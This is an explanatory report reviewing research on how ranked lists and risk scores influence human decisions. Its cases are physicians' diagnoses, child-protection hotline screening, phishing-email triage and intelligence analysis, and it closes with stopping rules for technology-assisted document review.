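Kostopoulou's *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians* reports a Greek replication of a British trial that tested this idea. In the British trial, 297 general practitioners diagnosed nine simulated patients on a computer and could request more information about each. One group worked unaided. The second group saw a list of possible diagnoses before requesting any information. The third group gave a diagnosis first, then saw the possibilities that their questions hadn't ruled out, and could change their answer.

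Physicians' diagnostic accuracy was 63% without suggestions, 69% with early ones and 65% with late ones. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.31 times as high with early suggestions as with none (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66), while late suggestions had no clear effect. The 4-point gap between early and late suggestions could be due to chance, so these results do not establish that early suggestions work better than late ones.

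The early lists averaged 17 diagnoses, always included the correct one and appeared in random order, so physicians benefited from seeing a wider set of possibilities without any help from ranking. The trial doesn't show what happens when the correct diagnosis is missing. If early suggestions influence a physician's thinking more than late ones, an incomplete list could do more harm when shown early.

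A later tool for general practitioners did rank its suggestions, based partly on how common each condition was, and updated the ranking as the physician entered more symptoms. According to Pulse, 34 general practitioners who used it with actors playing patients diagnosed 58% of cases correctly, compared with 50% without it. Ranking by frequency helps with typical patients but tends to push rare conditions down the list.

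*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians should see an AI's analysis before or after making their own diagnosis. Seventy US physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's analysis before answering. The other answered first using conventional resources, then saw the analysis and could revise. The second group's average score was 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% after. The AI-first group averaged 85%, which wasn't significantly higher than 82%, but it scored 8.9 points higher than the second group on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

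When physicians consulted the AI second, scores on those decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found no significant benefit from an ordinary language model on the same cases. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to their system's design, which compares the physician's reasoning with the model's. Their participants had also used AI more than those in the earlier trial, which might explain part of the improvement.

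The order also affected the model. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of cases when the physician answered first, but in only 3% when the model went first. This happened even though the researchers had told the model to disregard the physician's answers. The FBI's second pass over tips, as Kaiser described it, could have the same weakness. Having examiners judge first can protect them from the language model's influence, but if the model can see how they flagged a tip, it may repeat their mistake instead of catching it.

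### From one patient to thousands of tips

The physicians in these trials saw the whole case, and the software ranked possible explanations of it rather than cases. The trials are therefore evidence only about the last step of the detection chain, judging an item that someone has already opened. They apply more directly to an analyst weighing several explanations of one event, such as who was behind an attack.

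Physicians also tend to get better feedback than analysts. Later tests or the course of an illness usually show what a patient had, so hospitals can find out how often the software's lists were wrong. Analysts rarely learn whether they were right to dismiss a tip, which makes it harder for them to know when to distrust the software.

Almost every case in these trials was also a known disease that a well-read physician could have named without help. A novel threat may not match anything an analyst has seen or read about, so analysts may be less able than Harada's physicians to supply the answer the software left out.

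## How child-protection workers respond to risk scores

Screening calls to a child-protection hotline resembles tip triage more than diagnosing patients does. Teachers, relatives and strangers report that a child may be in danger, often with few details, and the agency can't visit every family. Workers decide whether to send an investigator ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, they almost never learn how their decisions turned out, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). Intelligence analysts likewise seldom learn whether they were right to dismiss a tip.

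Several US agencies now give child-protection workers a computer-generated risk score for each case, and researchers have studied how the scores affect real decisions. These workers consider cases one at a time rather than working down a list sorted by score, so the studies can show how a score affects a worker's judgment of a case, but not how a low rank affects the chance that anyone opens it.

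### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County introduced its screening tool in August 2016. The software searches county records about everyone named in a report, including earlier reports, jail records and use of public benefits. In the original version, one model estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home, and another the chance that someone would report the child again. Each model converted its estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and the worker saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the report.

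A removal score of 18 or more also triggered a "mandatory screen-in" label, though workers could still screen out the case if a supervisor approved. A child with a removal score of 12 and a re-report score of 19 would be shown with a score of 19 but no label.

Allegheny County has since dropped the re-report model, because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. In a 2024 research summary, its Department of Human Services described a newer display that hides the number at both extremes. If the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the home, workers see a "high-risk" notice and the software selects "screen in" by default. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, they see a "low-risk" notice and the default is "screen out". Supervisors can override either default.

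### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared decisions from the 19 months before the tool was introduced with those from the first 17 months after. They studied 11,802 reports, leaving out those that the law required the county to investigate.

Workers screened in about 45% of cases in both periods, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it has staff for. But the mix of cases changed. The share screened in rose from 58% to 71% among cases with a removal score of 18 or more, and fell among cases with low and moderate scores. With a fixed number of investigations, screening in more high-scoring cases means screening in fewer others. If a fifth of cases had scores that high, for example, a 13-point rise among them would mean a drop of about 3 points among the rest.

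Some of the scores workers saw were wrong. A software fault made some database searches return zero, so a score might not reflect a family's history. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right. The researchers later calculated what each score should have been and compared it with what workers saw and did.

| What the worker saw | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label (all cases) | 66% |
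| "Mandatory" label shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |

Workers were good at avoiding omission errors. They screened in cases with wrongly low scores about twice as often as other cases with the same displayed score. They also screened in about the same share of cases that should have been labeled "mandatory" whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

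The evidence on commission errors is more mixed. Workers overrode 43% of the mistaken "mandatory" labels, compared with 34% of all such labels. But below the highest range of scores, they were not clearly less likely to screen in a case when its score was too high. One reason may be that the rule made it harder to screen out a high-scoring case than to screen in a low-scoring one. Some workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree with it, according to a summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

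The 57% figure isn't a commission error rate, because some of those cases may have deserved a 17 and workers would have screened in many of them without the label. Later events do suggest that workers were right about the wrongly low scores. Among screened-in cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for services in more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. This comparison covers only investigated families.

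The rate at which workers screened in the highest-risk cases rose by 13 points after the tool arrived, which is puzzling because the displayed score made so little difference in those cases. The tool may have prompted workers to look more carefully at every family's history, which would have helped them even when the score was wrong. Or the fault may have mostly affected families with long histories that were hard to miss.

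De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could look up the correct records themselves and had learned to do the job before the tool existed. Neither explanation is very reassuring about novel threats. The researchers counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model would have produced with the right data. But an analyst facing a novel threat may see a low score from a model that is working as designed, with no correct record elsewhere to contradict it.

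### Overrides and racial disparities

Human overrides can correct a biased score, but using a score can also reduce racial bias in workers' decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 Allegheny reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, workers screened in reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving white children. The overall gap shrank by 3.3 points afterward. Among reports scoring 18 to 20, a gap of about 9.2 points shrank by 6.0. The overall gap partly widened again in later years, but the reduction among these high-scoring reports lasted.

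The researchers credit much of the reduction to the rule that made "screen in" the default for high scores. If they are right, much of the reduction came from limiting workers' discretion, since overriding the default required a supervisor. Supervisors did so fairly often, overriding about a quarter of mandatory screen-ins in an earlier study that the county cites and a third in De-Arteaga's data.

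In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that Cheng's team compared workers' decisions with those the tool would have made with no human input, which is a purely theoretical comparison because the county never meant the tool to work alone. Both findings can be true, because workers using the tool may produce smaller disparities than either the tool or the workers would alone.

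Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked for missed cases, which were reports that workers screened out but where a child entered foster care within six months. The rate fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for reports involving white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for those involving Black children. It fell among high-scoring reports and stayed about the same among those with low and medium scores. If low scores had made workers careless, misses should have risen among low-scoring reports.

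This is some of the best evidence that a low score needn't cause omission errors, but it has weaknesses. Foster care placements reflect only harm that somebody later noticed, and other things may have changed between the two periods. Two of the three researchers also built the tool under contract with the county.

### Trials that randomized access to the score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five workers heard the full allegation read aloud. For about half of the households, chosen at random, they could then look up each child's risk score, and they recorded doing so at least 73% of the time. The whole team had to agree on the decision.

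Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. They also did 0.05 standard deviations better on an index of six hospital measures associated with abuse and neglect (p = .046). The researchers chose the six measures in advance, but not the index that combined them. The index result is only just statistically significant, so the true benefit could be very small.

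The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who later turned out to be at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health. They weren't following the score, since they investigated about the same share of cases overall and no more of the high-scoring ones.

The score used the family's past but not the new allegation. Grimon and Mills think it spared teams some of the work of piecing together the history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The teams' notes support this, as they contained more discussion of topics such as family structure and recent changes in circumstances. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the score would have done alone. That comparison relies on modeling, because the law didn't allow a trial in which the algorithm decided.

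*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports another trial, in which decisions seem to have shifted more toward the score. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a score alongside the usual records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest.

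More placements don't necessarily mean better decisions, since a high score could simply make supervisors more suspicious. The trial also found fewer later reports of maltreatment, which is more encouraging, although placing a child in foster care may reduce reports about the home anyway. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

### Attention to extreme scores

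Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed transcripts of real meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a similar tool. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report. Some teams, chosen at random, looked up the score after their first discussion and could then reconsider.

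Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored the middle. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that means." This was partly sensible, because risk doesn't rise evenly with the score. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, the predicted chance of removal was under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. A ranked queue puts an item that scores 12 ahead of one that scores 11 even if the difference means almost nothing.

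Workers welcomed scores that matched their own view, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question one. When a score didn't match, workers usually found a reason to discount it. One team screened out a report that scored 19 because the problems in the family's record were "from the past". Many of these reasons were good, since the tool did leave out the new allegation, but nobody objected to that omission when the score agreed with the team. These workers seem to have been anchored more on their own first judgment than on the score.

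Only two decisions changed because of a high score, both toward more scrutiny. In one, a team that had planned to screen out an unclear report of physical abuse reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, workers alerted colleagues who were handling an open report about the same child after seeing a score of 20.

Scores had no statistically significant association with decisions (p = .72), but 207 reports are too few to rule out a substantial effect. The published estimate and standard error are compatible with a score of 20 either tripling the odds of an investigation, compared with a score of 1, or reducing them by about 85%. The workers also knew that researchers were recording them, which may have made them more careful to justify their decisions. According to Eiermann and colleagues, a larger trial in the same county found that teams with access to scores were slightly more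 likely to screen in high-risk cases.

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines another western US county, where a technical limitation prevented teams from seeing scores in afternoon meetings but not in morning ones. Access to the score appeared to reduce the share of lower-risk reports that teams screened in, without increasing the share for higher-risk reports. For reports in the "low" category, the estimated reduction ranged from about 14 percentage points without controls to 9 with the full set. The effects faded over time.

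After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average scores were the same. This comparison is weaker than it seems because the researchers had no reliable record of which earlier meetings were in the morning, so they couldn't check whether morning and afternoon teams already made different decisions before the tool arrived.

Haim and Vaithianathan also compared reports just above and below the boundaries between the tool's five color-coded risk categories. Crossing from "high" to "very high", which turned the display from orange to red, made teams more likely to screen in a report. Most of the other boundaries had no effect. This fits the idea that workers react mainly to extremes, and suggests they may respond to a warning color even when the underlying risk barely changes.

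### Why the results differ

| Study | Who decided | High-scoring cases | Low-scoring cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | One worker, with a supervisor's approval to screen out the highest scores | More screened in | Fewer screened in |
| Baron and colleagues | Supervisors | More services and placements | Little change |
| Grimon and Mills | Teams of about five | No increase in investigations | Fewer investigations of Black children |
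| Eiermann and colleagues | Teams | Two decisions changed | No clear effect |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Teams of up to four | No change | Fewer screened in, fading over time |

Scores increased action on the highest-scoring cases where individual workers or supervisors made the decisions, but had little effect on those cases where teams decided. Team discussion may protect against anchoring because a colleague can point out what the score leaves out. But Allegheny also had a rule that favored screening high-scoring cases in for investigation, and the agencies differed in many other ways. None of these studies randomly assigned workers to decide alone or in teams.

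The studies also measured different things. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the score apparently helped workers choose better among high-scoring cases without changing how many of them were investigated. An agency that judged its software by how often staff agreed with it would have missed that benefit, and might have counted agreement caused by anchoring as a success.

### Whether an analyst's queue has the same protections

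The most important protection is probably that someone has to decide every case. Allegheny workers had to read every report, even one that scored 3. In a queue with a cut-off, nobody would have been able to notice a wrong score below it. Workers screened in almost 60% of the cases with wrongly low scores in the 11-to-15 range. They would have caught about 30% if they had opened only half of those cases, and none if the cut-off had been 18.

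If a person assesses every call and electronic tip the FBI receives, as Maguire said, then those calls and tips have this protection, but low-scoring social media posts don't.

Child-protection workers also had information that let them challenge the score. The Colorado teams knew the new allegation, which the software didn't use, and the Allegheny workers could look up the records behind the number. A tip examiner often has only the text that the model scored. An analyst who can search other databases is better able to challenge the score, but only if there is time to run those searches on items that look unimportant.

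Team discussion would be hard at the scale of a tip line. Allegheny makes a little over 80 screening decisions a day, while the FBI receives about 4,300 tips a day. If teams of five spent 12 minutes on each tip, the FBI would need about 540 people working full eight-hour days on discussion alone. It could reserve discussion for a small sample or for difficult cases, but someone would first have to identify the difficult ones.

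Workers who have done the job without a scoring tool may also be getting rarer. Allegheny's workers had learned to judge reports before they saw any scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues weren't sure that people hired later would do as well. The FBI has used its scoring tool since 2019, so some of its current examiners may never have done the job without it.

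## What studies of intelligence and security analysts have found

Some security software closes low-scoring items before anyone reads them, whereas child-protection workers have to decide every case. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested one such product, Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, with 167 professional security analysts. The agent classifies e-mails that employees have reported as suspicious and writes a short explanation of each verdict. Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was evaluating its own product.

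### A randomized trial of a phishing queue

Each analyst judged 25 e-mails one at a time, without going back, and could earn more by being fast and accurate. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the e-mails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- The "aware" group (56) saw the e-mails that the agent had marked malicious first, along with its verdicts and explanations.
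- The "blind" group (59) saw the e-mails sorted in the same way, but without the verdicts and without knowing that software had sorted them.

The trial therefore manipulated rank order, but it moved a block of e-mails to the front and didn't vary each e-mail's position separately.

The agent had classified all 93 e-mails correctly, so Bono created mistakes by swapping some of its verdicts and explanations. Each queue had five e-mails with a "malicious" verdict and twenty with a "benign" verdict, and one verdict in each group was wrong.

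Bono calculated that the aware group found up to 6.5 times as many malicious e-mails per minute as the control group. The calculation treated the aware analysts as having read only the e-mails marked malicious, because the real product closes the others automatically, but in the experiment they read all 25. Bono also assumed that the agent never errs and that 11.8% of e-mails are malicious, as in the original collection. With an agent that had 80% precision and 80% recall, and a queue in which 20% of e-mails were malicious, the figure fell to 3.1 times.

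Most of the gain comes from not reading harmless e-mails. If 11.8% of a queue is malicious and analysts read only that part, they encounter threats 1 ÷ 0.118 = 8.5 times as often. The actual gain was lower because they spent longer on each malicious e-mail.

Bono attributes 83% of the gain to prioritizing the queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations, based on a comparison of the aware and blind groups. But "prioritizing" here means leaving out the e-mails marked benign. An analyst who reads a whole queue will find the same number of threats per hour in any order, unless the order affects judgment, so sorting alone saves time only if the analyst stops before the end.

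Aware analysts spent 53% more time on each malicious e-mail than the control group did (p = .006), and about the same time on the whole queue. Bono concludes that they used the verdicts to direct their attention. But most malicious e-mails were at the front of their queue, while those in the control group's queue could be anywhere. The aware analysts may have spent longer on them because they worked more slowly at the start, as the fingerprint examiners may have done. The blind group's times would help settle this, but Bono doesn't report them.

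### Threats that the agent marked benign

The table shows how analysts judged each kind of e-mail. The control group never saw the agent's verdicts.

| E-mail | Analysts' answer | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, marked malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Benign, marked malicious | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Benign, marked benign | Benign | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, marked benign | Benign | 46% | 17% |

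The differences in the first two rows aren't statistically significant, so there is little sign that analysts accepted the agent's alarms without checking them. They were much more willing to accept its judgment that an e-mail was benign. Each analyst saw one malicious e-mail that the agent had marked benign, and about 26 of the 56 aware analysts missed it, compared with about 9 of the 52 in the control group (p = .001).

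This is strong evidence that a machine's verdict can make security professionals miss a threat they have opened. It doesn't show the effect of rank alone, because the e-mail's low rank, the verdict and the explanation all suggested that the e-mail was harmless. The explanation was also unusually persuasive, since Bono adapted it from a harmless e-mail of a similar kind. The blind group's miss rate would isolate the effect of rank, but the paper doesn't report it.

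Some of the deference was reasonable. Bono had told the aware analysts that "benign" verdicts were right about 95% of the time, which was true in this experiment. Across the twenty e-mails marked benign, these analysts raised an average of about four fewer false alarms than the control group and missed 0.29 more threats. That is a good trade unless missing a threat is more than about 14 times as bad as raising a false alarm, so it may be acceptable for ordinary phishing but would be a bad trade for tips about mass shootings.

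The aware analysts caught 54% of the malicious e-mails that the agent had marked benign, though Bono argues that analysts gain little from seeing e-mails with that mark, so the agent should close them. If the agent flags four-fifths of all malicious e-mails and analysts catch 88% of those, analysts who read only the flagged e-mails will catch 70% of the total (0.8 × 0.88). Reading the rest as well adds 11 percentage points (0.2 × 0.54), which brings the total to 81%.

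The control group's recall was 79%. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates that closing the "benign" e-mails lowers recall by 4 percentage points compared with the control group. Bono treats this as no loss because it isn't statistically significant (p = .497), but the estimate is also compatible with a loss of about 15 points.

### The case for ranking

The extra reading would take a lot of time. Going by the average times in the trial, aware analysts needed about 4 minutes per threat found among the e-mails marked malicious and almost 70 minutes per threat among those marked benign. A manager with a fixed number of staff has a good reason to start with the e-mails marked malicious.

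The case is even stronger when threats are rarer. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large security operations center, an office that watches an organization's computers for attacks. Only about 0.01% of its daily alerts came from real attacks. At that rate, 100,000 alerts contain ten real ones. Suppose analysts have time to read 5,000 of them, at a minute each, and the software puts eight of the ten real alerts among its top 5,000:

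| What analysts read | Real alerts found | Hours of reading per real alert |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 alerts in order of arrival | 0.5 on average | 167 |
| The top 5,000 in the ranking | 8 | 10 |
| The other 95,000 in the ranking | 2 | 792 |

Reading in order of arrival would also leave alerts unread, including an average of 9.5 of the ten real ones. A fair assessment of the ranking would count the 7.5 extra real alerts it brings forward as well as the two it leaves unread.

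A ranking can even help with novel threats that it scores badly. It puts a given kind of threat in front of analysts more often than arrival order does whenever:

P(above cut-off) > share of the queue that analysts read

Suppose a novel threat has a 20% chance of scoring above the cut-off. Compared with reading in arrival order, ranking makes analysts four times as likely to see the threat if they read 5% of the queue, but less than half as likely if they read half of it. A threat that the software ranks near the bottom, like the courier who stays home, is less likely to be seen under ranking unless analysts read nearly everything.

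Reviewing items in arrival order also has the advantage of spreading misses across different kinds of threat. With a ranking, analysts repeatedly miss the same kinds, which an adversary can learn to exploit.

### Experiments with intelligence reports

A guide from CREST, a British center for research on security threats, describes a tool called TIDE that ranks intelligence reports. An analyst reads some reports and scores how interesting they are. The software infers rules from those scores and uses them to rank the other reports.

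Researchers tested TIDE with more than 450 invented reports of intercepted communications, some about a planned terrorist attack in a European city. The participants were postgraduates at the University of Portsmouth and several staff from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of Britain's Ministry of Defence. Those using TIDE scored 18 to 22% of the reports, compared with 65% for those without it, and finished 59 minutes sooner on average. Their accuracy was also higher, at 0.63 to 0.88 across five risk levels compared with 0.59 to 0.74.

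This is encouraging for ranking, but the researchers compared people with and without the tool and didn't vary the order in which it listed reports. Accuracy was the share of all judgments that were correct, and most reports came from police or civilians, so someone could score well by dismissing nearly everything. The guide reports that TIDE users did identify a larger proportion of the terrorists' messages, but doesn't include the numbers. The relevant reports also concerned a single plot, so rules learned from a few of them would probably fit the others, making this an easier test than one with a second, unrelated plot.

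Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, tested a search tool with 29 German soldiers, most or all of them in a master's program in intelligence. The soldiers had 30 minutes to answer questions about a poison gas attack in Syria using 50 news articles. Fourteen had AI search, automatic summaries, and highlighted names and places, while the other fifteen had an ordinary keyword search.

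The AI group averaged 18.2 points and the keyword group 11.5 (p = .007). The AI group's probability estimates for various claims were also closer to those of seven experienced military analysts. The tool helped most with questions that had short, factual answers. It had no clear benefit on questions that required weighing conflicting accounts, but the groups may have been too small to reveal one. Nitzl and colleagues didn't manipulate rank order either, and the AI group had several aids at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of better search rankings.

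Patterson, Roth and Woods (1999), in *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload*, observed ten US intelligence analysts with 7 to 30 years' experience. Their managers had picked them as among the best in their divisions, but few were experts on rockets. Each had to explain why an Ariane 5 rocket had failed in 1996, using a collection of about 2,000 documents.

All ten analysts missed some of the nine documents that the researchers considered most valuable. Four analysts who found and relied on some of those documents took longer, read more and made fewer false statements than four who didn't. This fits the idea that stopping early leads to more errors, though the more thorough analysts may have differed in other ways.

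The search program sorted results by relevance score by default, and the researchers didn't vary this. One analyst with 18 years' experience first opened the third item on the list, which was about a different rocket failure in 1994. He was surprised that the program hadn't sorted by date, and changed the order himself. But he had already narrowed his search from 250 documents to 42 and then to 29, about 1.5% of the collection, and he never widened it.

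Other research on working analysts relies on observation and interviews. In *Exploring the Analytical Processes of Intelligence Analysts*, Chin, Kuchar and Wolf (2009) watched analysts organize and triage information in two scenarios. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) consulted people involved in intelligence work about machine learning. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, CETaS concluded that software could help analysts triage information, but that how they treat its output depends heavily on the setting. A later CETaS report, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), examined what senior officials need in order to use AI-enriched intelligence wisely. Such work can show what analysts want from a tool and whether they say they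 trust it, but people may not notice how much a rank or score affects them.

### Whether analysts distrust the machine

Analysts who distrust software might ignore its scores, which would limit rank anchoring. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) gave 57 master's students eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Center. They attributed each report's final recommendation to either a human expert or an AI algorithm.

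Students tended to disagree with recommendations labeled as AI. Expertise in machine learning made no difference, but students who knew more about security were more likely to agree with the recommendations. This suggests that experienced analysts may not be the most skeptical, but the evidence is weak because the participants were students with a mix of experience. The experiment doesn't test ranking because every student judged all eight reports and none of the reports had a priority score.

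Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

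When the algorithm's advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the general public 18.2%. Across all counted trials, including those with correct advice, the figures were 3.9% and 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may help, but the cadets also did better in practice rounds and took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The researchers adjusted for practice scores but couldn't separate the effects of training from those of the date.

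The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials, which it calls algorithm aversion. This figure is probably far too high. The paper describes counting only trials where the algorithm contradicted the cadet, but its total of 516 is close to the number of easier trials in which cadets received any advice from the algorithm (236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524). The total therefore seems to include many trials in which the two agreed, so the cadet had no reason to change anything.

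A more useful result for triage is that cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference. A high score might similarly sway analysts by signaling confidence. But the experiment had no queue or ranking, and cadets had to judge every aircraft. Kahn and colleagues also note that they couldn't measure omission errors, because nobody could revise an answer without first receiving advice.

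Security operations staff face large numbers of alerts and seem to rely heavily on scores. In a survey of 87 core studies of alert screening, Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who cope with large numbers of false alarms by skimming according to severity, trusting the tool's severity scores too much, and suppressing whole categories of alert. Much of the evidence is qualitative, so it doesn't show how many attacks analysts miss in this way. Only a small subset of the studies tested systems in real operations, and many others used standard datasets.

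The distrust among the Dutch students and the reliance among security staff may both be real. Someone with eight reports to read has time to question a recommendation. An analyst with thousands of alerts needs some way to choose which to read, and can think poorly of a severity score but still use it because nothing better is available.

### A queue with seeded threats

No experiment described here varied the ranks of individual items in a long queue that practicing intelligence analysts read under time pressure. Bono's trial comes closest, but it used phishing e-mails, and every participant read the whole queue.

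In a better test, researchers would mix items from closed cases, including some real threats, into a queue that analysts work through during ordinary shifts. They would give each added item a high or low rank at random. Some analysts would see scores that matched the ranks and others would see only the order, to separate the effect of the score from the effect of position. A third group would read items in order of arrival, so that researchers could measure the benefit of ranking. Some of the added threats should be of a kind that researchers had removed from the model's training data.

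The software would record whether analysts opened each seeded item, how long they spent on it and what they decided. Comparing judgments only on opened items could mislead, because analysts who reach low-ranked items may be unusually careful. Another group would therefore have to read every item, as the fingerprint examiners did.

Neglect should be fairly easy to detect. If analysts opened 33% of ambiguous items near the top and 4% lower down, as in the more optimistic estimate from web searchers, about 25 seeded items in each position would probably be enough. Detecting a 10-point drop in recognition, from 74% to 64%, would take about 330 opened items in each position. If analysts opened only a fifth of the low-ranked items, researchers would need to seed about 1,650 of them. All of these samples would need to be larger in practice, because judgments by the same analyst tend to be alike.

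Planting 1,650 low-ranked test threats in a live queue at five a day would take almost a year. Planting many more each day would make threats seem more common than they are, which could make analysts more alert and hide the anchoring effect. An agency would also have to remove the planted items before they reached investigators and make sure that the extra reading didn't delay a real tip. It could finish faster by having analysts work through a copy of an old queue, but they would know it was a test.

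## When reviewers stop reading

Without a stopping rule, analysts working down a ranked queue stop when the shift ends or they lose patience. Lawyers and systematic reviewers have worked out careful rules, because they may have to justify what they left unread. In a lawsuit, each side has to hand over the documents relevant to the case, often from a collection of hundreds of thousands. In a systematic review, researchers try to find every study on a question. Both groups use technology-assisted review, in which software ranks the documents by likely relevance and people read from the top.

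People can badly overestimate how much they have found. In *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman describe a 1985 study in which teams of lawyers and paralegals believed their searches had found 75% of the relevant documents, when they had found 20%.

Most stopping rules therefore aim for a recall target, the minimum share of relevant items that reviewers want to find before they stop. Targets of 70% or 80% are common in research on legal review, while *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* gives 95% as the usual benchmark for systematic reviews. But reviewers can't calculate their recall without knowing how many relevant items are in the unread pile.

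### The review loop

The ranking usually changes as people read. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, describe a widely used version of the process:

1. Reviewers give the software a short query, a topic description or one relevant document.
2. The software ranks the collection.
3. Reviewers read the top items and label each one relevant or not.
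4. The software learns from the new labels and ranks the unread items again.
5. Reviewers repeat steps 3 and 4 until they decide to stop.

If the ranking is good, reviewers find many relevant items early and fewer as they go on. The gain curve, which plots relevant items found against items read, therefore climbs steeply and then flattens.

### Rules based on what reviewers have found so far

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget, such as 4,000 items or 10% of the collection. It limits the workload but doesn't guarantee any level of recall. Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, simulated 35,000 screenings of five completed systematic reviews. On average, the last relevant study turned up after 2.9% of the records in one review and after 76.9% in another, so no single percentage would have suited both. The review with the 2.9% average had only ten relevant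 studies among 4,878 records, so the rarity of relevant studies doesn't explain the difference.

Another common rule is to stop after a run of irrelevant items, say 50 in a row. If a share e of the upcoming items is relevant and they come in random order, then:

P(next c items are all irrelevant) = (1 − e)ᶜ

With e at 2% and c at 50, this is 36%, so reviewers could easily stop while many relevant items remained. The rule is worse when relevant items are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 items, eight of the ten relevant ones were among the top 508. If those eight were scattered at random through the 508, reviewers would have a 43% chance of reading 50 irrelevant items first and stopping before they found any of the eight.

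Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, tested the 50-item rule on completed reviews. The rule saved 41% of the reading on average but missed a 95% recall target in 39% of runs.

Some teams combine several rules. *The AI risk repository* set four conditions for stopping: reviewers had to have found all the key papers, screened at least twice the estimated number of relevant records, screened more than 10% of all records, and seen 50 irrelevant records in a row. This is safer than relying on the run of irrelevant records alone. But reviewers already know about the key papers, so finding them is little reassurance that they have found the unfamiliar ones.

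The knee method, which Cormack and Grossman developed, looks for the bend where the gain curve flattens. The software draws a straight line from the start of the curve to the current point and takes the place where the curve rises furthest above it. It then compares the rate of discovery before and after that bend:

slope ratio = (relevant before ÷ read before) ÷ ((1 + relevant after) ÷ read after)

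Reviewers stop when they have read at least 1,000 items and the ratio is at least 156 minus the number of relevant items found, or at least 6 if they have found 150 or more. Suppose they find 200 relevant items in the first 400 and five in the next 600. The ratio, which adds one to the later count, is (200 ÷ 400) ÷ (6 ÷ 600) = 50. This is above 6, so they stop.

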